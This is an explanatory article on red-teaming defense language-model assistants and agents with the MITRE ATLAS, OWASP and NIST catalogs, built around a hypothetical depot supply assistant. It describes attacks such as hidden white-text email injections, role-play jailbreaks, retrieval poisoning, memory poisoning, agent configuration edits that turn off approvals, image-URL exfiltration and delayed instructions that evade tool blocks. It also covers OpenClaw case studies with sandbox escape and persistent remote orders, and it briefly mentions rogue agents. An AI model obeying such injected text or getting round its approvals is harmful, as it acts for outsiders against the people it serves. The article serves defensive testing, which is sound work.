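# Red-teaming defense language models and agents with adversarial machine learning catalogs

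## Language-model systems, attack catalogs and defense red-teaming

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to learn what a real enemy could do to it. The term comes from military planning. The US military helped popularize the method during the Cold War by appointing "enemy" teams to challenge its own strategies (WTOP, 2026). Computer security specialists later adopted it, and in recent years its use has spread to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting one word fragment at a time.

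The US Department of Defense (DoD) now uses language models in planning, intelligence and logistics. Public catalogs help its testers choose which attacks to try. The main one is ATLAS, MITRE's free collection of attacks on AI systems. MITRE is a nonprofit corporation that does research for the US government.

Attacks on language models are often very different from ordinary hacks. The attacker may need only a way to get text to the model, not a stolen password or a flaw in the code, because of how the surrounding software supplies the model's input.

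### How an application builds the model's input

A hypothetical sustainment assistant is used at a military repair depot by a supply officer, who works with it in plain English. Sustainment is the military's word for keeping equipment supplied and in working order. The assistant reads emails from contractors and maintenance reports from units, and it can search a collection of manuals, supply rules and old reports. Its four tools read stock records, draft transfer orders to move parts between depots, send messages and open web pages.

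Suppose the officer asks whether the depot has enough hydraulic pumps for next month. The application adds the question to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on what the assistant is for, which tools it has and what it must not do. Then it searches a document collection called the retrieval store. Typically, software has already cut the documents into passages and stored with each one a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The application converts the question into the same kind of list, finds the passages whose numbers are closest and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

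The model receives all of this as one long text and produces a continuation. The continuation may be the answer or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs, here the stock-records tool and the pump's part number. The model cannot open a database itself, so ordinary software recognizes the tool call, runs the query and appends the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, sometimes making more calls, until it writes a final answer. A language model that calls tools over several steps to finish a task is an agent.

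By the last step, the text may contain the developer's rules, the officer's question, a page from a manual, a contractor's email and a row of stock figures. Only the developer and the officer should give the assistant instructions. But IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that system prompts and user input are both strings of ordinary language, so the model cannot tell instructions from input by their type. The email and the manual page are also ordinary language, so the model cannot tell them from instructions by type either.

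Developers put labels around outside material, and model makers train their models to give the system prompt priority. These measures make attacks harder, but the labels are more text in the same stream, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form that expects data such as a name, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database engine never treats the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. David C writes that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", a token being a word or a piece of one. He thinks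 it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and he advises developers to reduce the likelihood and the damage instead. His judgment is about today's models and doesn't prove that a better design is impossible, but it is the sensible assumption for anyone testing a system now.

Attacks on a language model can do more harm when the model has tools. David C likens the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. He tells designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker effectively controls the tools. In that case, an outsider who can email the depot might be able to use the sustainment assistant to draft the depot's transfer orders and send messages from inside the department.

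### Prompt injection, jailbreak and retrieval poisoning

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types it as a user. In the indirect form, the attacker hides it in material that the model will read. For example, a contractor could add a line in white letters at the foot of an email, asking any software that summarizes the message to finish with a remark about pineapples. When a supply officer asks for a summary, it ends with that remark, although nobody at the depot made a mistake and the contractor never had access to the assistant. MITRE's ATLAS entry *LLM Prompt Injection* also includes a "triggered" form, which a user's action or an event in the system sets off.

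Attackers have reportedly tried prompt injection outside the laboratory. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that advises state and local governments, warned in *Prompt Injections* (2026) that attackers were testing injections to steal information and gain access to networks. The warning relied on open-source reporting and concerned civilian offices.

A jailbreak gets a model to produce or do something that its safety training or guardrails (the filters and rules developers put around it) should prevent. The attacker is usually the user. For example, a homework helper for children might refuse to swear, but do so when a pupil asks it to write a pirate's lines for the school play. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* lists role play as a common strategy, along with escalating slowly over many turns and hiding the request in a code or another language. An attacker who has a copy of the model can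 instead alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that it refuses less.

Retrieval poisoning means planting material in a retrieval store so that the model repeats or obeys it. Suppose someone saves a notice in the depot's shared folder that gives the canteen's closing time as two, though it closes at four. A week later a mechanic asks the assistant about lunch, the search finds the notice, and the assistant repeats the wrong time. A false notice that is easy to find is enough, even without any instructions in it, and its author may be long gone by the time it works. According to MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, an attacker may write the content so that it always comes up for a particular question, and may include false information, hidden instructions, or both. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* describes content aimed at the person reading the answer, who trusts the system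 and so trusts the planted text.

These categories overlap. A planted file that carries commands is both an injection and a poisoning, and an injected instruction can attempt a jailbreak. The distinctions still help in choosing a fix, since tighter control over who may save files in the shared folder would have stopped the canteen notice but not the pirate.

### What a catalog entry holds

MITRE modeled the form of ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of ordinary intrusions into computer networks. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces that catalog to FMX, a research environment that MITRE set up in 2010 on a working part of its own corporate network. One team played intruders while another tried to detect them, and both needed a common vocabulary for what the intruders were doing. MITRE drew up the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013 and published it in May 2015,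 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. Version 20, of October 2026, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

A tactic is the attacker's goal at a given moment, and a technique is a way to reach it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an intruder who wants login credentials (the tactic) and gets them by dumping the ones stored on a computer (the technique). A sub-technique narrows the technique to one place where the computer stores them. A procedure is what a particular intruder did, including the tool used.

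ATLAS has the same parts, and its jailbreak entry shows why MITRE separates goals from methods. An attacker may jailbreak a model to get past its guardrails and obtain forbidden text, which MITRE calls defense evasion, or to make an agent use its tools on their behalf, which is privilege escalation. The technique is the same, but a tester has to look for evidence of success in the model's output in the first case and in the tool's log in the second.

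The catalog's other two kinds of entry are mitigations and case studies, as MITRE's public data files, *ATLAS Data* (2021), show. A mitigation is a countermeasure, which MITRE links to the techniques it should weaken. A case study follows one real incident or research demonstration step by step and assigns each step to a technique. If the contractor in the earlier example had asked for the depot's stock figures, a case study might record that he placed text in an email (indirect prompt injection), that the assistant called its message tool on his behalf (tool invocation), and that the figures left the depot. A tester can use this record as part of a test plan, trying each step in turn and noting where the attack fails.

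MITRE describes the ATLAS techniques as complementary to those in ATT&CK, and real attacks may well combine the two. For example, an intruder could break into a file server by ordinary means and then poison the retrieval store kept there. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) justify a separate catalog on the grounds that traditional cybersecurity models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI opens. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and users can filter its techniques by maturity to tell emerging threats from established ones.

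Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK, a catalog of known attacker behavior, as a checklist. They call full coverage unrealistic and point out that one technique may have many procedures, so a defense against one procedure can miss the others. The warning applies even more to language models, because a filter can block a known phrase but, as David C notes, an attacker has endless ways to reword it.

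### What the department means by a red team

In the department a cyber red team is a formal thing. Under DoD (2024), its Instruction 8585.01, the members may be military, civilian or contractor staff, and they have authority to emulate a potential adversary's attack on a particular mission or capability and to demonstrate the operational effect. The National Security Agency certifies the teams and US Cyber Command accredits them. They work in three roles:

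- Testers attack a system that the department is still acquiring. They may do so openly and together with the system's owners.
- Assessors work on live networks, where only a few "trusted agents" know what the team is doing.
- Aggressors play the enemy in exercises and imitate, if they can, one specific threat actor.

The red team would normally test the sustainment assistant before it went into use. Afterward the team reports the vulnerabilities it found, its methods and any effect on the mission, and the organization that owns the system writes a plan, with dates, for correcting the faults.

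Strom and colleagues reserve "red teaming" for exercises that do not start from intelligence about known adversaries. They call exercises that do "adversary emulation", which is roughly the aggressor's job. In AI, the term is used more loosely and can mean any organized session in which people try to make a model misbehave. The department's AI staff have also used it this way. Readers therefore learn little from an announcement that a red team has examined a chatbot unless they also know who the testers were and what they were allowed to attack.

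A benchmark puts the same fixed questions to every model, with no opponent adapting to the answers, and yields a score that makes models easy to compare. Benchmarks for retrieval systems have mostly measured accuracy and tolerance of errors that get into documents by accident. A red team instead picks a goal, such as getting the assistant to draft an order that nobody requested, and changes its approach after each failure. Even if the assistant correctly answered 95 percent of a thousand questions on supply rules, the tester would not know how it responds to white text hidden in an email.

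A compliance check starts from a list of requirements, such as the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides much of the department's network infrastructure. For each requirement, DISA supplies a general check and a fix, and it grades vulnerabilities by severity. Category I, the most severe grade, covers vulnerabilities whose exploitation would directly and immediately cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. DISA disclaims any warranty that applying every setting will make a system fully secure. The sustainment assistant could pass all the checks and still follow the contractor's hidden line, because that weakness does not come from a setting.

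Several offices share this work. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the department's adoption of data tools and AI. The Chief Information Officer (CIO) sets policy for the department's networks and their security, and issued the red-team instruction. The Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial technology into military use. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees testing of new systems under realistic conditions and arranges red teams for some of those tests. The department now also calls itself the Department of War, so recent documents may use either name.

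Any of these offices will also ask what data a system holds. The department grades cloud services by impact level (IL), and DoD (2025) currently has four:

| Impact level | Data that the cloud service may hold |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information that needs no special control |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information: not secret, but restricted by law or policy |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems |
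| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret |

DISA leaves missions above Secret to other rules. A named official must also accept a system's remaining risk before it goes into use.

The sustainment assistant is assumed to run at IL5 because its maintenance reports and stock records are sensitive but not secret. IL5 governs where the service runs and who may connect to it, but it does not change how the model handles text. A contractor's email enters the same single stream as it would in a commercial chatbot.

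## How ATLAS, OWASP and NIST added attacks on language models and agents

MITRE and Microsoft released the first version of ATLAS in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix. At the time, much of the research on attacking machine learning concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as harmful and harmless files. *What Is MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from the security training company CyberDefenders, describes a 2020 attack by Microsoft's own red team on a model that approved requests for cloud computing. The team queried the model enough to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs that it misjudged, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests that it should have refused.

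Two of the catalog's tactics suit attacks of this kind and have no counterpart in ATT&CK. AI Model Access covers an attacker's efforts to reach a model by sending it queries or obtaining its internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the model or crafting inputs to fool it. When the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, the catalog held 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE (2021).

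Some of the old wording survives in the July 2026 data file of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026). The file defines the tactic Defense Evasion as avoiding detection by AI-based security software, such as a malware detector. MITRE connects jailbreaks with this tactic, although a pupil who persuades a homework helper to swear isn't hiding from any detector. Execution means running malicious code, and MITRE lists prompt injection under it, although the contractor's hidden line about pineapples contains no code. A tester who planned from the tactic names alone could miss both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

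### The 2023 update and the incidents behind it

On November 6, 2023, MITRE (2023) announced that it and Microsoft had extended ATLAS to generative AI. The new entries, dated October 25 in the data file, included LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), with direct (AML.T0051.000) and indirect (AML.T0051.001) forms, and LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054). In these identifiers, "AML" stands for adversarial machine learning, "T" stands for technique, and digits after a second dot mark a sub-technique. MITRE also created entries for leaking data through a model (AML.T0057), extracting its system prompt (AML.T0056) and abusing its plugins (AML.T0053). Plugins were an early kind of tool that let a chatbot open web pages or use other services.

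Two tactics, Privilege Escalation and Credential Access, have the same date. A malware classifier only returns a verdict, so it has few permissions useful to an attacker. A chatbot with plugins may hold passwords and act on other systems, so an attacker who controls its output gains access that he did not already have.

MITRE tied the update to incidents that users or security researchers discovered in 2023. In the ChatGPT plugin privacy leak, an attacker could put instructions on a website and wait for a user to have ChatGPT read it through a plugin. The instructions then took over the chat session and sent out the conversation history. ATLAS has since added LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), which covers one way data can leave a chat like this. The attacker gets the model to include an image in its answer, with the private data in the image's web address. The user's software fetches the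 image automatically, and the attacker reads the data from the request to his server. A test of the sustainment assistant therefore has to include the window that displays its answers as well as the model.

MathGPT was a website that used OpenAI's GPT-3 model to answer math questions. An outsider could use prompt injection to read the host computer's settings, including the site's GPT-3 API key, and could then have run up charges on the account or brought the service down. The weakness was partly an ordinary security mistake, because the key was stored where code written by the model could read it. The site's operators mitigated the weakness after it was disclosed.

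PoisonGPT was an already trained language model that had been altered to return false facts and uploaded to the largest public site for sharing models. The attack involved no hostile prompt, and ATLAS classifies it as a supply chain compromise (AML.T0010). If a defense office built an assistant on such a model, a red team that only talked to the finished product would be unlikely to come across one altered fact. The team would have to check where the model came from and whether the file matched the publisher's original.

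These cases showed that the attacks worked on products in use, but not how often criminals or foreign services were attempting them. MITRE's announcement describes what an attacker could do with the weaknesses rather than any actual losses.

### The retrieval entries of 2025

ATLAS already had entries for poisoning training data. Retrieval poisoning needs no access to training, and MITRE gave it a separate entry, RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), dated March 12, 2025. Several neighboring entries have the same date, and MITRE's descriptions of them together outline an attack method.

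The attacker first finds out which sources the system searches, by reading public documentation or by questioning the system and noting the sources it mentions (Gather RAG-Indexed Targets, AML.T0064). He then writes a text that the search is likely to find (Retrieval Content Crafting, AML.T0066) and places it somewhere the system indexes, which is the poisoning step. He may also hide instructions from human readers (LLM Prompt Obfuscation, AML.T0068), for example in white letters like the contractor's, in the pixels of an image or in a file's metadata.

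False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) makes part of one document look like a separate document. Suppose the false notice about the canteen also contains a passage laid out as its own document, with a title, a date and the base commander as author. The retrieval store holds one file, but the model processes it as two documents and may attribute the closing time to the commander. According to MITRE, this gets past tools that monitor the data, and an administrator can't delete the false document directly because it exists only inside another one. The attacker may also manipulate the citations in the answer (AML.T0067.000), for example by having the system accurately cite a file he wrote.

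A tester can turn each entry into a question about the depot. Can an outsider learn which folders the sustainment assistant searches? Can he get a file into one of them? Does the search return it, and does the answer show the officer where the claim came from? Even a failed attack is informative, because the tester knows which step stopped it. LLM Prompt Self-Replication (AML.T0061), from the same date, covers an injected prompt that makes the model copy the prompt into its output. The tester therefore also asks whether assistants at other depots read this one's messages, because if they do, a prompt in one email could spread to all of them.

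### The agent techniques of autumn 2025

Data release 5.0.0, listed under September 2025 on MITRE's updates page, added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, nearly all about agents. MITRE developed them with Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents.

AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) changes what an agent carries forward from earlier work. Many assistants remember a user's preferences between sessions, and the model writes to that memory during ordinary conversation. In the memory form (AML.T0080.000), an instruction injected through an email, for example, can therefore add a false preference that lasts long after the email is gone. In the thread form (AML.T0080.001), the instruction stays in one conversation. MITRE's example is an agent in a workplace chat channel, where one member's message can affect what the agent later does for everyone.

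Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) targets the file that sets an agent's standing instructions, its tools and the actions that need a person's approval. An attacker who can edit this file can turn off the approval requirement, and the change affects every agent that shares the file. In Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), the attacker has the agent put stolen information in an email or a shared document, using a tool that works as its developers intended.

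Other entries from the release concern permissions. MITRE notes under Data from AI Services (AML.T0085) that an agent may have access to tools and data that its users cannot open directly, so an attacker who controls the conversation can collect more than the user could. RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) covers passwords in internal documents that the retrieval store has indexed.

The release also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation but kept the number AML.T0053, so reports from 2023 and 2024 that cite the old name refer to the same entry. The old name suggested that the attacker had broken the plugin, while the new one also fits cases where a working tool is used on the attacker's behalf.

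MITRE kept adding agent entries in the following weeks. It added Lateral Movement, the tactic of going from one system to the next, on October 27, 2025, and Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), which covers planting a prompt by email, service ticket or shared document, on October 29. Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (AML.T0094) followed on November 4. Some agents block certain tools during any turn in which the model has read outside material. An attacker can get around this by telling the model to wait for the user's next request, when the restriction may have lapsed. A test that sends one email and asks for one summary would miss this attack.

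The catalog had more than doubled by then. MITRE's changelog for release 5.0.0 lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. The July 2026 file has 16 tactics, with the addition of Lateral Movement. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a third-party index of MITRE's May 2026 file, lists 101 techniques.

### Maturity grades

Release 5.0.0 also gave each technique a grade for the evidence behind it. MITRE defines three:

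- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or in a demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident against a system that uses AI.

The grades of the entries that matter most for the sustainment assistant, in MITRE's July 2026 file, were these:

| Technique | Identifier | Created | Grade |
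|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | AML.T0051 | October 2023 | Realized |
| Direct | AML.T0051.000 | October 2023 | Realized |
| Indirect | AML.T0051.001 | October 2023 | Demonstrated |
| Triggered | AML.T0051.002 | November 2025 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0053 | October 2023 | Demonstrated |
| LLM Jailbreak | AML.T0054 | October 2023 | Realized |
| RAG Poisoning | AML.T0070 | March 2025 | Demonstrated |
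| AI Agent Context Poisoning | AML.T0080 | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | AML.T0081 | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0086 | September 2025 | Realized |
| Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | AML.T0093 | October 2025 | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | AML.T0099 | November 2025 | Feasible |

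The creation dates come from the same file and don't always match the changelog, which lists the triggered form of prompt injection in the September release.

Teams can use the grades to decide what to test first. A team with one week might try the Realized techniques first, because real attackers have already used them, then the Demonstrated ones, and the Feasible ones if time remains. In its report on the OpenClaw agent, discussed below, MITRE (2026) treats maturity as a proxy for the likelihood of a real-world attack.

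The proxy is weak for a defense system. A planner who kept only the Realized entries in the table would drop indirect injection, retrieval poisoning and tool invocation, and so would miss nearly everything the contractor did. The Center for Internet Security's warning that attackers were already trying injections suggests that the Demonstrated grade for the indirect form may be out of date. The grades also depend on what becomes public. A foreign intelligence service that had manipulated a military assistant would not disclose it, and the department might well classify the incident. So a Realized grade is good evidence that an attack is practical, but a lower grade is weak evidence that capable states haven't tried it.

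The grades are also not always consistent. Exfiltration through an agent's tool is one way of misusing a tool, yet its entry is graded Realized and the general entry for tool invocation only Demonstrated, possibly because the exfiltration entry also covers tools that were malicious from the start. Extracting a system prompt is graded Feasible under AML.T0056 but Demonstrated under AML.T0069.002, which describes almost the same thing. Grades also change over time. Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) was graded Demonstrated in MITRE's February 2026 report and Realized in the July file.

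The "platforms" field is at least as useful for a first selection of techniques. It marks each technique as relevant to predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or ordinary enterprise systems. ATLAS now includes attacks carried out with AI as well as attacks on it, and many of the former are marked only for enterprise systems. The entry for Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102), for example, describes how APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, had a publicly hosted model write commands for its malware. This is a serious concern for the people who defend the depot's computers, but it gives a tester nothing to try on the sustainment assistant.

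This filter needs checking by hand too. Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) also has only the enterprise mark, but it covers cases where an AI agent opens a hostile web page on a user's behalf, and one of the assistant's four tools opens web pages.

### Monthly releases and the OpenClaw report

When MITRE moved to monthly updates, it began naming releases by year and month, such as 2026.05 and 2026.07. Much of the recent growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024 with member companies. Cunningham and Dotter credit it with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies by the April 2026 updates. They don't break these figures down by release, so the figures can't safely be added to the changelog's totals. They thank 16 companies, mostly banks, security vendors and technology firms. The list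 includes Booz Allen Hamilton, a large defense contractor, but no military organization, so the catalog probably reflects commercial systems better than those of a repair depot.

Secure AI also helped produce what Cunningham and Dotter call the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report. This appears to be MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, dated February 9, 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and can use the user's accounts and files without constant supervision. Users extend it with "skills", small packages of instructions and code that other people publish. MITRE mapped four cases from late January and early February to ATLAS techniques and published each as a case study.

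In ATLAS case study AML.CS0048, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw installations whose control panels anyone on the internet could open. The configuration files held credentials for connected applications. By typing into the chat window, he could also use the agent's skills to take full control of the container, the isolated environment where the agent ran.

For the poisoned skill (AML.CS0049), researchers published a package with a hidden malicious prompt. They exploited flaws in the registry's interface to inflate the skill's download count to more than 4,000 within an hour, which made it look popular and safe. Running the skill allowed the attacker to execute any code on the user's machine.

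The one-click attack (AML.CS0050) started with a link to a web page. The page reached the agent's local control service through the user's browser, changed the configuration to turn off confirmations, and ran commands outside the sandbox. Ordinary web flaws mattered more than injected text in this attack, which is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-25253.

The case closest to the contractor's email is AML.CS0051. Researchers at HiddenLayer, a security company, put an indirect injection on a web page and imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to separate its control messages from other text. The model treated the page's text as a control message and called a tool that runs commands without restriction. The resulting script wrote lasting instructions into the agent's future system prompts, and from then on the agent fetched new orders from a server the researchers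 controlled.

MITRE traced part of the problem to OpenClaw's memory, which stored text from web pages, user commands and output from other people's skills in the same form, with no trust level or expiry date. The agent's long-term records therefore had the same lack of separation as a model's input. If the sustainment assistant's developers gave it a memory, a tester should check how it labels what it stores. The assistant has no tool for running commands, so sandbox escape is a less likely route.

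*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on. The recurring ones were prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. These are a reasonable place to begin testing, but security researchers found or staged all four cases in the investigation, and four cases about one product cannot establish what hostile states prefer. MITRE also listed the mitigations for malicious links, sandbox escape and configuration changes only as still under investigation.

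ATLAS entries can change between releases, so a test report should give the release, number and name of each entry together. Otherwise a reader two years later may look up the wrong one. The OpenClaw report's entry Prompt Smuggling via Public-Facing Application seems to be called Prompt Infiltration in the July file. That file skips from AML.T0103 to AML.T0105, and a broader entry on publishing poisoned material may have absorbed AML.T0104. One entry links to "Steal Web Session Cookie" under AML.T0103, which is the number of Deploy AI Agent. On July 31 MITRE also widened AI Agent Tool Invocation to cover agents that open other installed applications through special links, possibly without the usual confirmation from the user.

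### The OWASP lists

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit whose volunteers have published a list of the ten most serious risks in web applications since 2003. It published its first list for language-model applications in 2023, revised it in November 2024 as *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, and added *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025.

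| | LLM applications (2025) | Agentic applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack |
| 2 | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation |
| 3 | LLM03 Supply Chain | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| 4 | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| 5 | LLM05 Improper Output Handling | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution |
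| 6 | LLM06 Excessive Agency | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning |
| 7 | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| 8 | LLM08 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | ASI08 Cascading Failures |
| 9 | LLM09 Misinformation | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| 10 | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | ASI10 Rogue Agents |

OWASP writes mainly for developers, and its entries describe weaknesses in an application and ways to prevent them, while ATLAS entries begin with what an adversary may do. The difference is clearest in Excessive Agency, OWASP's term for an application that lets a model do more than it should. An application can have this weakness without being attacked, and a model could do the same damage by mistake as it would if an attacker manipulated it. Misinformation, another OWASP entry, mostly covers plausible falsehoods that models produce without an attacker's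 involvement and that users believe.

OWASP also draws some boundaries differently from MITRE. It treats a jailbreak as a form of prompt injection, while ATLAS lists the two separately. It splits poisoning between LLM04, which centers on the data that shapes a model, and LLM08, which covers retrieval systems and the embeddings they search. A planted file in the depot's shared folder fits LLM08 better, although many people would look under LLM04 because it has "poisoning" in its name.

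The agentic list separates steps that the older list combines. Agent Goal Hijack covers an attacker changing the agent's goal. Tool Misuse and Exploitation covers an agent using its legitimate tools harmfully within its existing permissions. If the agent gains or borrows further permissions, the case belongs under Identity and Privilege Abuse. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation covers a person accepting a bad recommendation because the agent sounds competent. Rogue Agents covers agents that depart from their intended purpose, including when no outsider is steering them. A catalog of adversary behavior such as ATLAS has no natural place for an agent that goes wrong without an attacker.

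A red team can't use either list to determine when its testing is complete. The two lists have only 20 headings between them, and prompt injection alone covers the canteen notice's hidden commands, the homework helper's pirate and the contractor's white letters. A report that an assistant "passed LLM01" doesn't show which of these attacks the testers tried, or how many times.

### NIST's taxonomy and MITRE's D3FEND

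The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, sorts attacks into classes and defines the terms in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. The report separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI. Within each, it classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

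NIST's main classes of attack on generative AI are supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. In a direct prompting attack, typically a jailbreak, the attacker is the system's own user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls a resource that the model reads, a capability NIST calls "resource control", and the user is often the victim. NIST treats poisoning a retrieval system's document collection as indirect prompt injection, while ATLAS lists it as a separate technique.

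In NIST's scheme, an attacker aims to make a system unavailable, violate its integrity, compromise privacy, or enable misuse, which means getting past the restrictions on what a model will produce. These goals help define what counts as a successful attack. If the contractor wants the depot's stock figures, the test concerns privacy, and if he wants an order that nobody requested, it concerns integrity. The taxonomy covers agents only briefly. Vassilev and colleagues note that agents are open to the same prompting attacks as language models and that tools increase the possible harm, but they don't define separate classes for the misuse of each kind of tool.

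CyberDefenders advises readers to use ATLAS for techniques and cases, and NIST and OWASP for vocabulary and framing risk. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because the catalogs differ most in their vocabulary. OWASP lists jailbreaks under prompt injection, NIST lists them under direct prompting, and ATLAS gives them their own heading. Before a test, a red team and the system's developers should agree on whose definitions to use.

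MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalog of defensive measures. It links attacks to defenses through "artifacts", which are files, messages, processes and other digital objects that an attacker touches and a defender can protect. If an attack works through an email, for instance, a measure that analyzes email is a candidate defense. D3FEND also displays ATLAS techniques, but this does not guarantee that a tester can look up an attack on an agent and find a defense.

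The lookup returns nothing for at least two of the agent techniques. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* defines AML.T0099 but lists no artifacts for it, and D3FEND cannot infer a defense without them. MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* has the same gap. It describes AML.T0104, the number missing from the July 2026 ATLAS file. For now, the mitigations in ATLAS itself are the better place to look.

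### One attack in four catalogs

Suppose the contractor who sends emails to the depot hides an instruction in one of them for any assistant reading it to prepare an order moving the depot's spare hydraulic pumps to a different depot. The supply officer asks the sustainment assistant to summarize the morning's email. The assistant follows the hidden instruction and calls the tool that drafts transfer orders. The draft appears among several genuine ones, and the busy officer signs them all.

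| Step | ATLAS | OWASP, LLM applications | OWASP, agentic applications | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor plants the email | AML.T0093 Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application; AML.T0068 LLM Prompt Obfuscation | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Resource control, an attacker's capability |
| The assistant obeys the hidden line | AML.T0051.001 Indirect, possibly AML.T0051.002 Triggered | LLM01 Prompt Injection | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Indirect prompt injection |
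| The assistant drafts the order | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | LLM06 Excessive Agency, arguably | ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Integrity violation, an attacker's goal |
| The officer signs it | Impact, a tactic | No close match | ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | No class of its own |

ATLAS separates the delivery of the email from the model following the instructions in it. Both OWASP lists combine the two steps because, for a developer, they are one weakness. The separation helps a tester, who might find that the depot's mail filter removes white text, so the attack fails at delivery even though the model would have followed the instructions. If the report listed only LLM01, a reader couldn't tell whether the filter or the model had stopped the attack.

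Two competent testers could also disagree about whether the injection is indirect or triggered. A user's action can set off a triggered injection, and the officer's request for a summary is such an action. But almost every indirect injection waits for somebody to ask the model something, so by that reasoning most indirect injections would also count as triggered. A workable convention is to reserve "triggered" for injections against assistants that act without anybody asking, such as one that processes each email as it arrives. MITRE notes that triggered injections often target agents that incoming events can activate, which supports this convention but doesn't settle the matter.

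Excessive Agency is the most doubtful label in the table. Drafting transfer orders is part of the assistant's job, and a person has to sign them, so its developers could fairly argue that they gave it no more power than it needs. A tester could answer that reading email and drafting orders shouldn't happen in the same turn. Tool Misuse and Exploitation avoids this argument because it covers legitimate tools used with granted permissions. The choice of label affects the fix, because an owner who sees "excessive agency" may remove the tool, while one who sees "tool misuse" is more likely to add checks on when the assistant may call it.

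The table has no jailbreak entry. The model's safety training doesn't forbid drafting an order for pumps, and the model broke no rule about harmful content. A red team that tested only the assistant's resistance to jailbreaks would give it a good result and miss the transfer.

The catalogs cover the officer's signature least. In ATLAS, this step fits the tactic Impact, whose definition covers business processes that look fine but that an attacker has altered for his own benefit. The closest technique is External Harms (AML.T0048), a broad entry for damage outside the AI system. Only the agentic OWASP list has an entry for a person's misplaced trust in what an agent has prepared. None of the four catalogs covers what the department loses when a unit's pumps go to the wrong place, so a red team has to learn that from the people who run the supply chain.

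Mapping attacks to these catalogs can also inflate a report. The table maps this one email to four or five ATLAS techniques, two entries in the older OWASP list and three in the agentic one. If the team listed each as a separate finding, the assistant would appear to have nine or ten faults, and a later version that still fell for the same email might appear to have improved because someone had removed a label. The report should count the attack as one finding and attach the labels to its steps.

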